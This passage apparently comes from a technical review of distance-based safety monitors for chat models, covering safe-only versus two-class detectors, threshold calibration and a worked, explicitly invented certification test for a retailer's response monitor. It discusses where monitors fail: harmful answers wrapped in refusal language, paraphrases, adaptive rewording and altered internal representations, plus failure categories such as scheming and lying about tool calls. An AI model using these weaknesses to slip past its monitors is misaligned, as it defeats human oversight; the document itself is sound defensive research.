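A more serious problem is that the safe test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, while the harmful ones came from other datasets, so a score that only detected a prompt's source could do well. Ganguly and colleagues report AUCs of 0.977 to 0.982 on toxic text in 14 languages for the version trained on English, and conclude that harmful content leaves the same geometric signature in every language. But if the safe test prompts were in English, a score that rated all non-English text as unusual would do just as well on the other languages.

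OR-Bench is a better check on false alarms because it contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. T3 flagged 22% to 25% of the benchmark's safe prompts when catching 95% of the harmful ones. A one-billion-parameter Llama Guard model flagged 15%.

### Unfamiliar conversations

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) supplements a guard model with distance. The researchers wanted to know whether a monitor would detect kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data. Existing guards were trained on too much safety data for a fair test, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure.

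They then fitted a Gaussian to the guard's final-layer activations on safe training conversations, and used a new conversation's Mahalanobis distance from it as a measure of unfamiliarity. The combined score is

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, d_M(x) ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest weight that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm. The threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. With Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, recall was:

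| Failure | Guard alone | Guard and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lying about a missing tool or failed call | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues summarise this as a rise in average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%, but those averages include the familiar harm. Over the seven unfamiliar failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. That is a real improvement at a low false-positive rate. In another model family, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a guard about 20 times larger used on its own. But the combined monitor missed more than 90% of the cases in each of the last three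 rows. It missed insecure code most often, which matters for the sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code.

The 1% false-positive rate held only for familiar conversations. When the researchers machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none, while the combined monitor flagged 98.4%. Translation should leave the content harmless, so the distance was responding to the language. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian reduced the false-positive rate to 7.6%, and average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%.

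Such a small addition can work because Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread in each direction. When the data hardly varied in a direction before, a few examples far out in that direction increase the spread and shrink every later distance along it. Distances for harmful Swahili conversations would presumably shrink too, so a developer who fixes false alarms this way should also check recall on harmful text in Swahili.

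### Averages, neighbours and trained boundaries

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, compare three ways of turning a prompt's hidden state into a score. At every layer, they compute three margins, each of which is higher for a prompt that looks safer:

$$m_{\text{centroid}} = \|h - \mu_u\| - \|h - \mu_s\|, \qquad m_{\text{neighbour}} = \bar{c}_u(h) - \bar{c}_s(h), \qquad m_{\text{linear}} = w^\top z + b .$$

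Here $\bar{c}_u$ and $\bar{c}_s$ are the average cosine distances to the $k$ nearest unsafe and safe training prompts, and $z$ is the standardised hidden state. An optimiser chooses $w$ and $b$ to separate the classes. Geometry-Lite summarises how the three margins vary across the layers in 39 numbers, such as the final margin and how often a margin is on the unsafe side, and gives these to a small classifier.

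Sim and Park tested nine chat models on seven safety benchmarks. Average AUCs were:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Geometry-Lite, all three margins | 0.955 |
| Trained linear boundaries, every layer | 0.954 |
| Best single-layer probe | 0.941 |
| Difference of means, every layer | 0.911 |

Trained boundaries alone came within 0.001 AUC of the full method, so centroid distances, neighbour distances and the summaries together added almost nothing. Each might still work fairly well alone, since they probably carry much of the same information. Averages without correction for spread did clearly worse, even with every layer available. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' results suggest that using the covariance matrix could recover some of that loss.

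The ranking changed when Sim and Park left one benchmark out of training at a time. On the hardest benchmarks (BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and ToxicChat), class averages kept their separation more reliably than trained boundaries. An optimised boundary can rely on any feature that separates the training classes, including quirks of particular datasets, and an average is less able to do this. For an operator who expects traffic to change, this result is a better reason to use distance scores than the overall AUC. The result applies to scores that use both a safe and an unsafe average.

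### The dispute over safe-only training

Advocates of training only on safe examples argue that harm is open-ended. Ganguly and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one pattern missing from a classifier's training data, while defenders must keep adding new patterns. A model of safe use doesn't need a list of harmful patterns, and T3 reached a high AUC on most of its benchmarks with as few as 500 safe examples. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes another such detector, a network that learns to reconstruct the internal representations of safe inputs and flags inputs whose representations it reconstructs poorly.

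Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, argue that these detectors mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for attacks. They retested JailDAM, a safe-only detector for models that accept images, after adding new kinds of harmless inputs, such as questions about medical scans. Precision fell from 95% to 57%. Part of that drop could come from having more harmless inputs to flag, but AUC, which doesn't depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless inputs, also fell, from 0.913 to 0.706.

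The objection has a firm basis in statistics. The best way to separate two known classes is to rank each input by

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{harmful})}{p(x \mid \text{safe})} ,$$

and a safe-only model estimates just the denominator. Suppose a question about a medical scan has a density of 0.001 under both classes, and a request for a weapon has 0.001 under safe and 0.1 under harmful. The ratios are 1 and 100, but a safe-only model gives the two inputs the same score.

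Hua and colleagues address this by subtracting the distance to harmful examples from the distance to safe ones, using either Mahalanobis distances or nearest neighbours. Even JailDAM improved when they trained a second copy on malicious inputs and compared the two. Its AUC rose from 0.789 to 0.915 on a harder benchmark. Their own Mahalanobis version reached an AUC of 0.986 with the image-and-text model LLaVA, though its false-positive rate was still 15%.

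Safe-only detectors can score well when a test's harmless inputs are all familiar. Hua and colleagues' safe-only Mahalanobis detector reached an AUC of 0.994 on JailDAM's original test, where all the harmless inputs came from the same dataset as the training examples. The detector could reach this score just by recognising that dataset, so the result is weak evidence that it can detect harm.

However, the advocates are right about new attacks. When the training data had no examples of a multi-turn attack that starts with innocent-looking requests, both of Hua and colleagues' two-class scores failed on it. Adding five to ten examples greatly improved detection, but someone has to notice the attack before they can collect examples. Two-class methods don't need detailed categories of harm, though. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) builds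 its prototypes from examples labelled only harmful or benign.

Requiring at least some harmful examples seems better, because a few dozen take little effort to collect and unfamiliar harmless text is common. A distance measured only from safe examples is still useful as a separate signal that a conversation is unlike anything in the training data. An operator could send such conversations to a reviewer and add the harmless ones to the safe set. Automatically blocking such conversations would have stopped nearly every Swahili speaker in the MOOD benchmark by Feng, Srivastava and colleagues.

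### Refusals and rewording

None of the three designs' main experiments measures false alarms on benign refusals, or compares harmful texts with verified paraphrases at a fixed threshold:

| Design | Scores | Benign refusals | Reworded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer prototypes | Prompts | Not applicable | Jailbreak prompts, without a paired comparison |
| T3 | Mostly prompts | No separate test | Requests disguised as study questions |
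| Guard with Gaussian distance | Conversations | No separate test | Jailbreaks, without a paired comparison |

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on responses in one experiment, using the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, as safe examples and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method scored close to chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, since many "safe" responses contained profanity and the two responses in a pair had cosine similarities above 0.95. This explanation is reasonable, because a rejected response may be worse than the preferred one without being harmful. But the result also means that nobody has shown that T3 can separate safe and harmful responses to the same prompt. In another experiment, T3 checked replies every 20 tokens as the model wrote them and slowed generation by 6% or less, but that experiment measured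 speed, not accuracy.

Neighbour statistics may handle benign refusals better than a centroid does. In the earlier toy example, refusals made up 5% of the safe set but barely moved the centroid, so the monitor still flagged a new refusal. With $k = 5$, a small cluster of similar refusals could make a new one look typical without any change to the other safe examples. The Swahili repair suggests that a Gaussian can also adapt to a few examples. However, a harmful response that uses refusal language might also fall inside the cluster and be missed.

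A low overall false-positive rate doesn't rule out frequent false alarms on refusals. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues set their threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on 2,160 safe conversations, so about 22 exceeded it. If 5% of the 2,160 conversations (108) were refusals, all 22 false alarms could have been refusals, and the monitor would have flagged about a fifth of the refusals while meeting its target.

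The most encouraging result on rewording is T3's AUC of 0.98 on HILL, an attack that turns harmful requests into questions from a curious student. At the threshold that caught 95% of them, T3 flagged 4.4% of safe prompts. The result would be more convincing if the safe prompts had been harmless student questions, because T3 may have detected the style rather than the harm. The same doubt applies to the 18-point gain on jailbreaks from adding Mahalanobis distance to a guard, because jailbreaks tend to be worded strangely and the distance is larger for unfamiliar text.

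## A worked certification test for a monitor

An operator can use a single test to fill the gaps in the evidence on refusals and reworded harm, though it takes a lot of labelling. Suppose a chain of hardware shops has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions, and the company wants to certify a monitor that checks each response before the customer sees it. The company, monitor and test results are invented, but a real operator would do the same arithmetic.

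### Fixing the claim

A certificate is a claim about one particular system, so the company writes down every part of that system before collecting test data:

| Part of the claim | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | A response is harmful if it gives usable help with breaking into a building, making a weapon or poisoning someone |
| Monitored model | One release of the chat model, with its current instructions |
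| Encoder | One fixed copy of all-mpnet-base-v2 |
| Score | Difference of means |
| Reference set | 2,000 harmless responses, including 400 refusals, and 400 harmful ones, including 100 with refusal language |
| Threshold | One number, fixed before the test |
| Unit | One response |
| Language and traffic | English questions from customers on the company's website |
| Maximum error rates | One limit for each of six test groups |
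| Confidence | 95% for all six limits together |

The unit matters because a false alarm becomes more likely with each additional check. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates this for agents that make several attempts at a task. If each of $n$ independent checks has a false-positive rate of $p$, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is 40% for ten checks at 5% each. For the hardware company, a rate of 1% per response would mean a false alarm in up to 9.6% of harmless ten-response conversations.

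The claim should specify the reference set, because changing it can greatly change what a detector catches. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a chat model's internal signals to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with examples of one attack, which adds a specially chosen suffix to a request, and then set the threshold again. With Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%. With Mistral, it fell from 44% to 32%, and average detection of the other 11 attacks fell from 47% to about 10%.

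### Why the claim gives error rates

The company could have promised a minimum AUC instead, but AUC says little about detection when false alarms must be rare. An April 2026 study by Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured how little. It scored harmful and harmless prompts using the activations of 12 small chat and base models, and compared the results with existing safety classifiers. The first three rows are averages over the 12 models:

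| Detector | AUC | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for AUC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Optimised angle | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The optimised direction and the difference of means differ by only 0.007 in AUC but by nine percentage points in detection rate. ShieldGemma missed about 70% of harmful prompts at this operating point, despite a high AUC of 0.939.

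Llorente-Saguer also scored prompts by their angle from the average harmless prompt, which is the safe-centroid rule applied to activations. On every model, this score had an AUC below 0.78 and caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts. These figures overstate how well an operator could do, because Llorente-Saguer reversed the score whenever its AUC fell below 0.5, which an operator can't do without harmful examples.

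The detection rates are less exact than they look. The test had 750 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate means seven or eight false alarms, and the true rate at such a threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.9%. Llorente-Saguer also set each threshold using the test data, whereas an operator has to choose one beforehand. The study scored prompts, so its figures don't estimate how well a response monitor would perform.

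### Six groups, six pass marks

The company tests each kind of response separately. The limit is the highest true error rate the company will accept, and the pass mark is the highest number of test errors that still supports a true error rate below the limit.

| Test group | Error counted | Limit | Test items | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless answers | False positive | 1% | 2,000 | 9 flagged |
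| Benign refusals | False positive | 1% | 2,000 | 9 flagged |
| Harmless discussion of dangerous subjects | False positive | 5% | 1,000 | 33 flagged |
| Plain harmful answers | False negative | 10% | 300 | 17 passed |
| Harmful answers with refusal language | False negative | 10% | 300 | 17 passed |
| Paraphrased harm | False negative | 10% | 300 responses, 10 paraphrases of each | 200 of 3,000 passed |

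The company chose the limits itself. It accepts more false alarms on dangerous subjects, such as how to store bleach safely or which locks resist drilling, because customers ask about them less often. A hospital or a locksmiths' supplier might reverse that choice.

Measuring groups of tasks separately matters because a pooled false-alarm rate can hide a problem concentrated in one group. In one experiment in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor raised two false alarms in 75 harmless cases, a rate of 2.7%. Both came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where the rate was 14.3%. Two alarms are too few to estimate that rate well, but they are enough reason not to assume the pooled rate applies to every task.

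The harmless items should come from a random sample of real traffic. The refusals should include both needless and justified ones, and both stock apologies and refusals that name the forbidden subject. Random sampling will produce some identical apologies, which is acceptable because it reflects how often customers see them. But 2,000 refusals generated from a dozen requests would provide only about a dozen independent cases, which is too few.

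The company can't collect harmful items from traffic in the same way. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, it would have to read about 300,000 responses to find 300. It will probably have to pay testers to elicit harmful answers from the model, so the limit will apply only to harmful answers like the ones those testers obtain. To build the last two groups, the company adds refusal language to one copy of each response and neutral sentences to a matched copy, and has people confirm that each paraphrase is still harmful.

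The groups should also not differ in trivial ways. Llorente-Saguer found that every harmful prompt from one dataset ended in a full stop, while almost none of the harmless prompts did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUC above 0.99 until Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation. The company should therefore run prompt-only and style baselines on its own test set.

### Deciding what is harmful

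Two or three people read each request and response against the policy, without seeing the monitor's score, the test group or each other's labels. They record whether the response contains harmful content and, separately, whether it refuses. Hiding the group is especially important for harmful responses that apologise, because a rater who expects refusals to be harmless could wrongly label them harmless, as a guard model can.

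The raters should grade separate parts of harm, as the experts did in SciHazard, published in July 2026. Li and colleagues gave those experts a written description of every grade. An answer gets a 2 for executability if critical gaps prevent anyone from carrying it out, and a 3 if the remaining gaps are not critical. It gets a 1 for added risk if the information is common knowledge, and a 2 if it is easy to find online. Agreement on the composite score built from these grades was 0.832 (Krippendorff's alpha), higher than on either grade alone.

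The company needs to turn such grades into a yes-or-no label, so it counts a response as harmful if it doesn't refuse in substance, has an executability grade of at least 3 and an added-risk grade of at least 2. It can't count every score above zero as harmful, because in SciHazard's formula an answer with the lowest grades still gets a quarter of the question's hazard grade. The company sets this rule before labelling and keeps borderline responses in the test, since removing them would make the test easier than real traffic.

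SciHazard's automated scorer checks for refusals separately, in two steps. It searches for stock refusal phrases, and if it finds one, a language model checks whether the response also contains substantive content. Only a response with a refusal phrase and no substantive content counts as a refusal. This procedure agreed with human labels on 498 of 500 responses. In both errors, the response contained technical content inside a long safety preamble.

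Li and colleagues also tested whether safety warnings affect the scores. Adding warnings to harmful responses without changing the harmful content lowered SciHazard's average score by 3.8% and that of StrongReject, an earlier automated scorer, by 53.7%. Altering critical values so that the procedures would no longer work lowered SciHazard's score by 27.3%. A good harm label should likewise change when the usable content changes and stay about the same when only the tone does.

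Each SciHazard item took about 2.7 hours, including two rounds of review. At that pace, 600 harmful responses would take about 1,600 hours, although advice about locks should take less time to check than a chemical procedure. Automated labelling is faster but can be badly wrong. Tehabsim and colleagues manually reviewed 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

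Even small labelling errors can decide the outcome. If 2% of the 2,000 "benign refusals" actually contain harmful content, a perfect monitor would flag those 40 responses and fail the test, which allows at most nine flags. The company should therefore have people recheck the flagged refusals. If they recheck only those, every correction will favour the monitor, so they should also recheck a random sample of the refusals it passed, without knowing which ones it flagged.

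### Correcting a rate for label error

The company also wants to know how often its assistant gives harmful answers about locks, blades and chemicals. It uses a language model to label 10,000 random responses on these subjects, and the model labels 300 (3%) as harmful. On responses that people have also labelled, the model correctly labels 90% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and 98% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

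If the true harmful share is $\theta$, sensitivity is $q_1$ and specificity is $q_0$, the expected share of harmful labels is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for $\theta$ to obtain the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.03 + 0.98 - 1}{0.98 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.01}{0.88} \approx 1.1\%.$$

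About 114 of the 10,000 responses are therefore harmful. The language model correctly labels about 102 of them as harmful, but it also gives that label to about 198 harmless ones. If the company had used these 300 responses as a harmful test group, about two-thirds of the group would have been harmless, and a monitor that correctly passed the harmless ones would have appeared to miss most harm.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a calibration set, which has to be large. If the 98% comes from 200 harmless responses with four errors, the 95% interval for specificity is about 95.0% to 99.5%, and the corrected harmful share could be between zero and 2.7%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) adds that more calibration data would narrow such an interval, but the correction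 would still be valid only if the labeller makes errors at the same rates on the new data.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the labeller is barely better than guessing. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the correction divides by 0.10, which makes any sampling error in the observed rate ten times larger.

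False labels matter most when harm is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of content breaks the rules and a labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable content as violating, about half of the violations it reports will be false.

### Setting the threshold

The company sets the threshold on responses that are in neither the reference set nor the test. Suppose it has 2,000 calibration refusals and the limit on the false-positive rate is 1%. If it sets the threshold so that 1% of them, or 20, score above it, the true false-positive rate will be over 1% about half the time, because the threshold depends on which refusals happened to be in the sample.

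Statisticians have ways to allow for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply two of them to monitors that raise an alarm when a safety score crosses a threshold. Conformal risk control keeps the error rate below a limit $\epsilon$ on average over the calibration sets that an operator might have drawn. If $k$ of $n$ harmless calibration items are flagged, the rule requires

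$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \leq \epsilon .$$

With 2,000 refusals and a limit of 1%, $k$ can be at most 19. The stricter method keeps the true false-alarm rate within the limit for nearly every calibration set, not just on average across them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses an exact version of this method, which chooses the largest $k$ for which at most 5% of calibration sets would give a true rate above the limit.

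| Rule | Calibration refusals flagged | False-positive rate on new refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate of 1% | 20 | No guarantee |
| Conformal risk control | 19 | At most 1% on average over calibration sets |
| 95% bound | 12 | At most 1% for at least 95% of calibration sets |

The last two rules differ more than they may appear to. With 19 flagged, the true rate would exceed 1% for about 47% of calibration sets, and lower rates for the others would offset this. The 95% bound is more useful to a company that will calibrate once and rely on the result. The company finds a threshold that meets this bound for each of the three harmless groups, using that group's limit, and adopts the highest of the three.

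Both guarantees depend mainly on the assumption that the calibration data are exchangeable with the data the monitor will score later. Data are exchangeable if shuffling the two sets together would not change their statistical properties, as when both are random draws from the same traffic. The labels must also be correct, and the company must fix the encoder, reference set and score before it looks at the calibration data.

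A guarantee on false alarms doesn't ensure that the monitor catches any harm, since a monitor that never flags anything has no false alarms. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, false alarms stayed within the limits on two sets of harmful conversations. The monitor caught nearly all the harm in one set, using a verifier trained for that set, but less than 80% in the other, using Llama Guard. An operator can limit missed harm instead, but then the false-alarm rate depends on how good the score is.

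The limits can fail badly when the exchangeability assumption does not hold. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for tasks such as answering questions and finding names in text. The error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusted the threshold as results came in did no better on these transfers, though it helped when conditions changed gradually. The study did not test harm monitors, and Kotte chose transfers where the model's ordinary error rate was already above the target, so 14 in 16 is not a general failure rate.

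Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar problem in jailbreak detectors. They set the threshold of one detector, MTK, to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. With that threshold, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the chat model. Recalibrating on real users' prompts lowered this rate to 3.2% to 5.4%, but average detection of jailbreaks with Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% detection rate had depended on a threshold that would have raised far too many false alarms in use.

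After fixing the threshold, the company runs the test once. If it adjusted the threshold based on the results and reran the test on the same items, those items would become calibration data.

### How many items are enough

The calculation that gave the sleeper-agent detector an upper bound of about 14% from 20 safe responses also gives the number of independent refusals, $n$, that the company needs to support a 1% limit when the monitor flags none:

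$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1 .$$

With 299 refusals and no flags, the company can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses the same formula to find the fewest harmless cases needed to support any threshold. A limit of 5% requires 59 cases, and a limit of 10% requires 29. One of the paper's experiments had only 23 independent cases, so no threshold qualified and the monitor raised no alarms. The paper correctly reports this as a failure to certify a threshold, not as a false-positive rate of zero.

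The company wants to publish bounds for all six groups and be able to rely on any of them, so each bound needs a stricter error level than 5%. If each had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%. Dividing the 5% equally gives each group 0.83%, which raises the number of refusals needed per group from 299 to 477. If the company wanted only a single verdict that required every group to pass, 5% per group would be enough, because a monitor that exceeds the limit in some group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test.

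A test that allows no errors will often reject a good monitor. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 0.3% is well within the limit, but it would flag none of 477 refusals only 24% of the time. If the test used 2,000 refusals and allowed nine flags, the same monitor would pass about 92% of the time. Both tests are equally good at rejecting a monitor with a rate of 1%, so the extra labelling mainly reduces the company's risk of rejecting a monitor that works.

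The paraphrase group has 3,000 items but far less information than 3,000 independent ones. If the monitor misses one paraphrase of a response, it will probably miss others. For $N$ responses with $m$ paraphrases each, and a correlation $\rho$ between the results for two paraphrases of the same response, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{300 \times 10}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 545 .$$

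Increasing the number of paraphrases per response from 10 to 20 would raise the effective size only to 571, and no number of paraphrases could raise it above 600. Using 600 different responses with five paraphrases each would give an effective size of 1,000 for the same 3,000 items. The company has to estimate the correlation from earlier data. If it were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the effective size with 10 paraphrases per response would be only 366, and the pass mark would have to be stricter.

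The company could avoid assuming a correlation by using a cluster bootstrap. It would repeatedly draw 300 of the original responses at random, with replacement, take all ten paraphrases of each, and measure how much the miss rate varied. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method on comments about 82 scientific papers. It also redraws the labeller's sensitivity and specificity each time, so the interval includes label error. The bootstrap fails if the monitor makes no errors, because every redrawn sample then has none either and the interval has no width.

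### The test result

The company runs its test and gets these invented results:

| Test group | Errors | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless answers | 5 of 2,000 | 9 | Pass |
| Benign refusals | 8 of 2,000 | 9 | Pass |
| Harmless discussion of dangerous subjects | 27 of 1,000 | 33 | Pass |
| Plain harmful answers | 11 of 300 | 17 | Pass |
| Harmful answers with refusal language | 41 of 300 | 17 | Fail |
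| Paraphrased harm | 174 of 3,000 | 200 | Pass |

The monitor missed 13.7% of harmful answers with refusal language, so the company can't issue the certificate. Overall, it missed only 226 of the 3,600 harmful items (6.3%), so a single pooled rate would have hidden the failure. The other five bounds remain valid because the company used the stricter level. For example, the company can state that the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless answers is below about 0.7%.

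Most of these results are also far better than the published evidence would lead us to expect. In Kadadekar's audit, a difference-of-means score that missed about 5% of harmful answers on PKU-SafeRLHF flagged 83% of the safe ones. A real monitor of this kind would probably fail the test on several groups by a wide margin, and a pilot with 50 items per group would be enough to show this.

The company might respond by adding more apologetic harmful answers to the reference set. That changes the score for every response, including benign refusals, a group that was only two flags from failing the test. The new monitor therefore needs a new threshold and fresh items in all six groups. Even with fresh items, each further attempt raises the chance that an unacceptable monitor passes. If the company tried five unacceptable monitors in turn, and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at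 least one passed would be about 23%.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that a later version passes, and that it catches 90% of harmful responses and flags 1% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of all the assistant's responses are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.90}{0.001 \times 0.90 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8.3\% .$$

Out of 100,000 responses, 100 would be harmful and the monitor would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 999 harmless ones, so a reviewer would find about 11 false alarms for every correct flag. At two minutes each, checking the 1,089 flags would take about 36 hours. Automatically blocking every flagged response would withhold 999 acceptable answers to stop 90 harmful ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is.

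The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct. Certifying that rate would require more than 3,300 harmless responses with no flags, even for one group at the ordinary 95% confidence level.

The company can't easily use production traffic to check for missed harm. Only ten of the 98,911 responses that the monitor passed would be harmful, so a person would have to read almost 10,000 to find one. An automated judge could read them all, but a report of no harm would be reassuring only if the judge reliably recognised harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that recognised about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in an AI agent's conversations. The paper concludes that, without independent human labels, a reported rate of zero from such a judge can't put any limit on the true rate.

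### When the certificate expires

The certificate becomes invalid when any part of the claim changes. A new encoder produces different vectors for the same text, so the old reference averages and threshold no longer apply. A new chat model, or new instructions for the existing one, also invalidates it because the responses will change.

In Llorente-Saguer's study, a direction fitted to activations from the base version of Gemma-3, before chat training, caught 17.5% of harmful prompts when applied to the chat version, at a 1% false-positive rate. A direction fitted on the chat version itself caught 75.1%. In the other three model families, reusing the old direction lowered the detection rate by 0.6 to 7.3 percentage points. An operator could not have known in advance which family would be the exception, so a monitor that uses activations needs a new test after each model update.

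A change in traffic can make a threshold unsuitable even if the chat model and encoder stay the same. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested a score based on a model's internal signals, keeping the threshold fixed while the harmless prompts changed. The score caught only 3% of one set of harmful prompts, although the best threshold for the new conditions would have caught 25%. For the hardware company, new traffic could mean questions in Spanish, a phone app that produces shorter answers or a new range of garden chemicals.

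The company can check for unannounced changes by labelling 500 random responses each month. If the false-positive rate were still 1%, the monitor would flag about five harmless responses, with less than a 1% chance of flagging 12 or more. Twelve false alarms would therefore be a good reason to suspend the certificate. A month with about five false alarms is weaker evidence that the monitor hasn't changed, because a sample of 500 would contain too few harmful responses to show whether it had started to miss more of them.

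### Deliberate evasion

These bounds don't apply to someone trying to evade the monitor. A miss rate below 10% describes harmful responses like those in the test, but an attacker looks for the ones that pass. If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of passing, an attacker who tried ten would succeed 65% of the time. Correlated errors lower that chance, but an attacker who finds a style that works can reuse it, and the monitor may then miss nearly all the harmful responses that attacker obtains.

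A larger fixed test set would not solve this, because its items don't change in response to the monitor. Tehabsim and colleagues used only published attacks, none of them adapted to the detectors, and still found large gaps in detection. They cite earlier work in which attackers who knew about a detector altered a model's internal representations to evade it. The hardware company can pay skilled people to get harmful responses past its monitor and record how long they take. This would show roughly how much effort evasion takes, but it would not set an upper limit on how often a more capable attacker would succeed.
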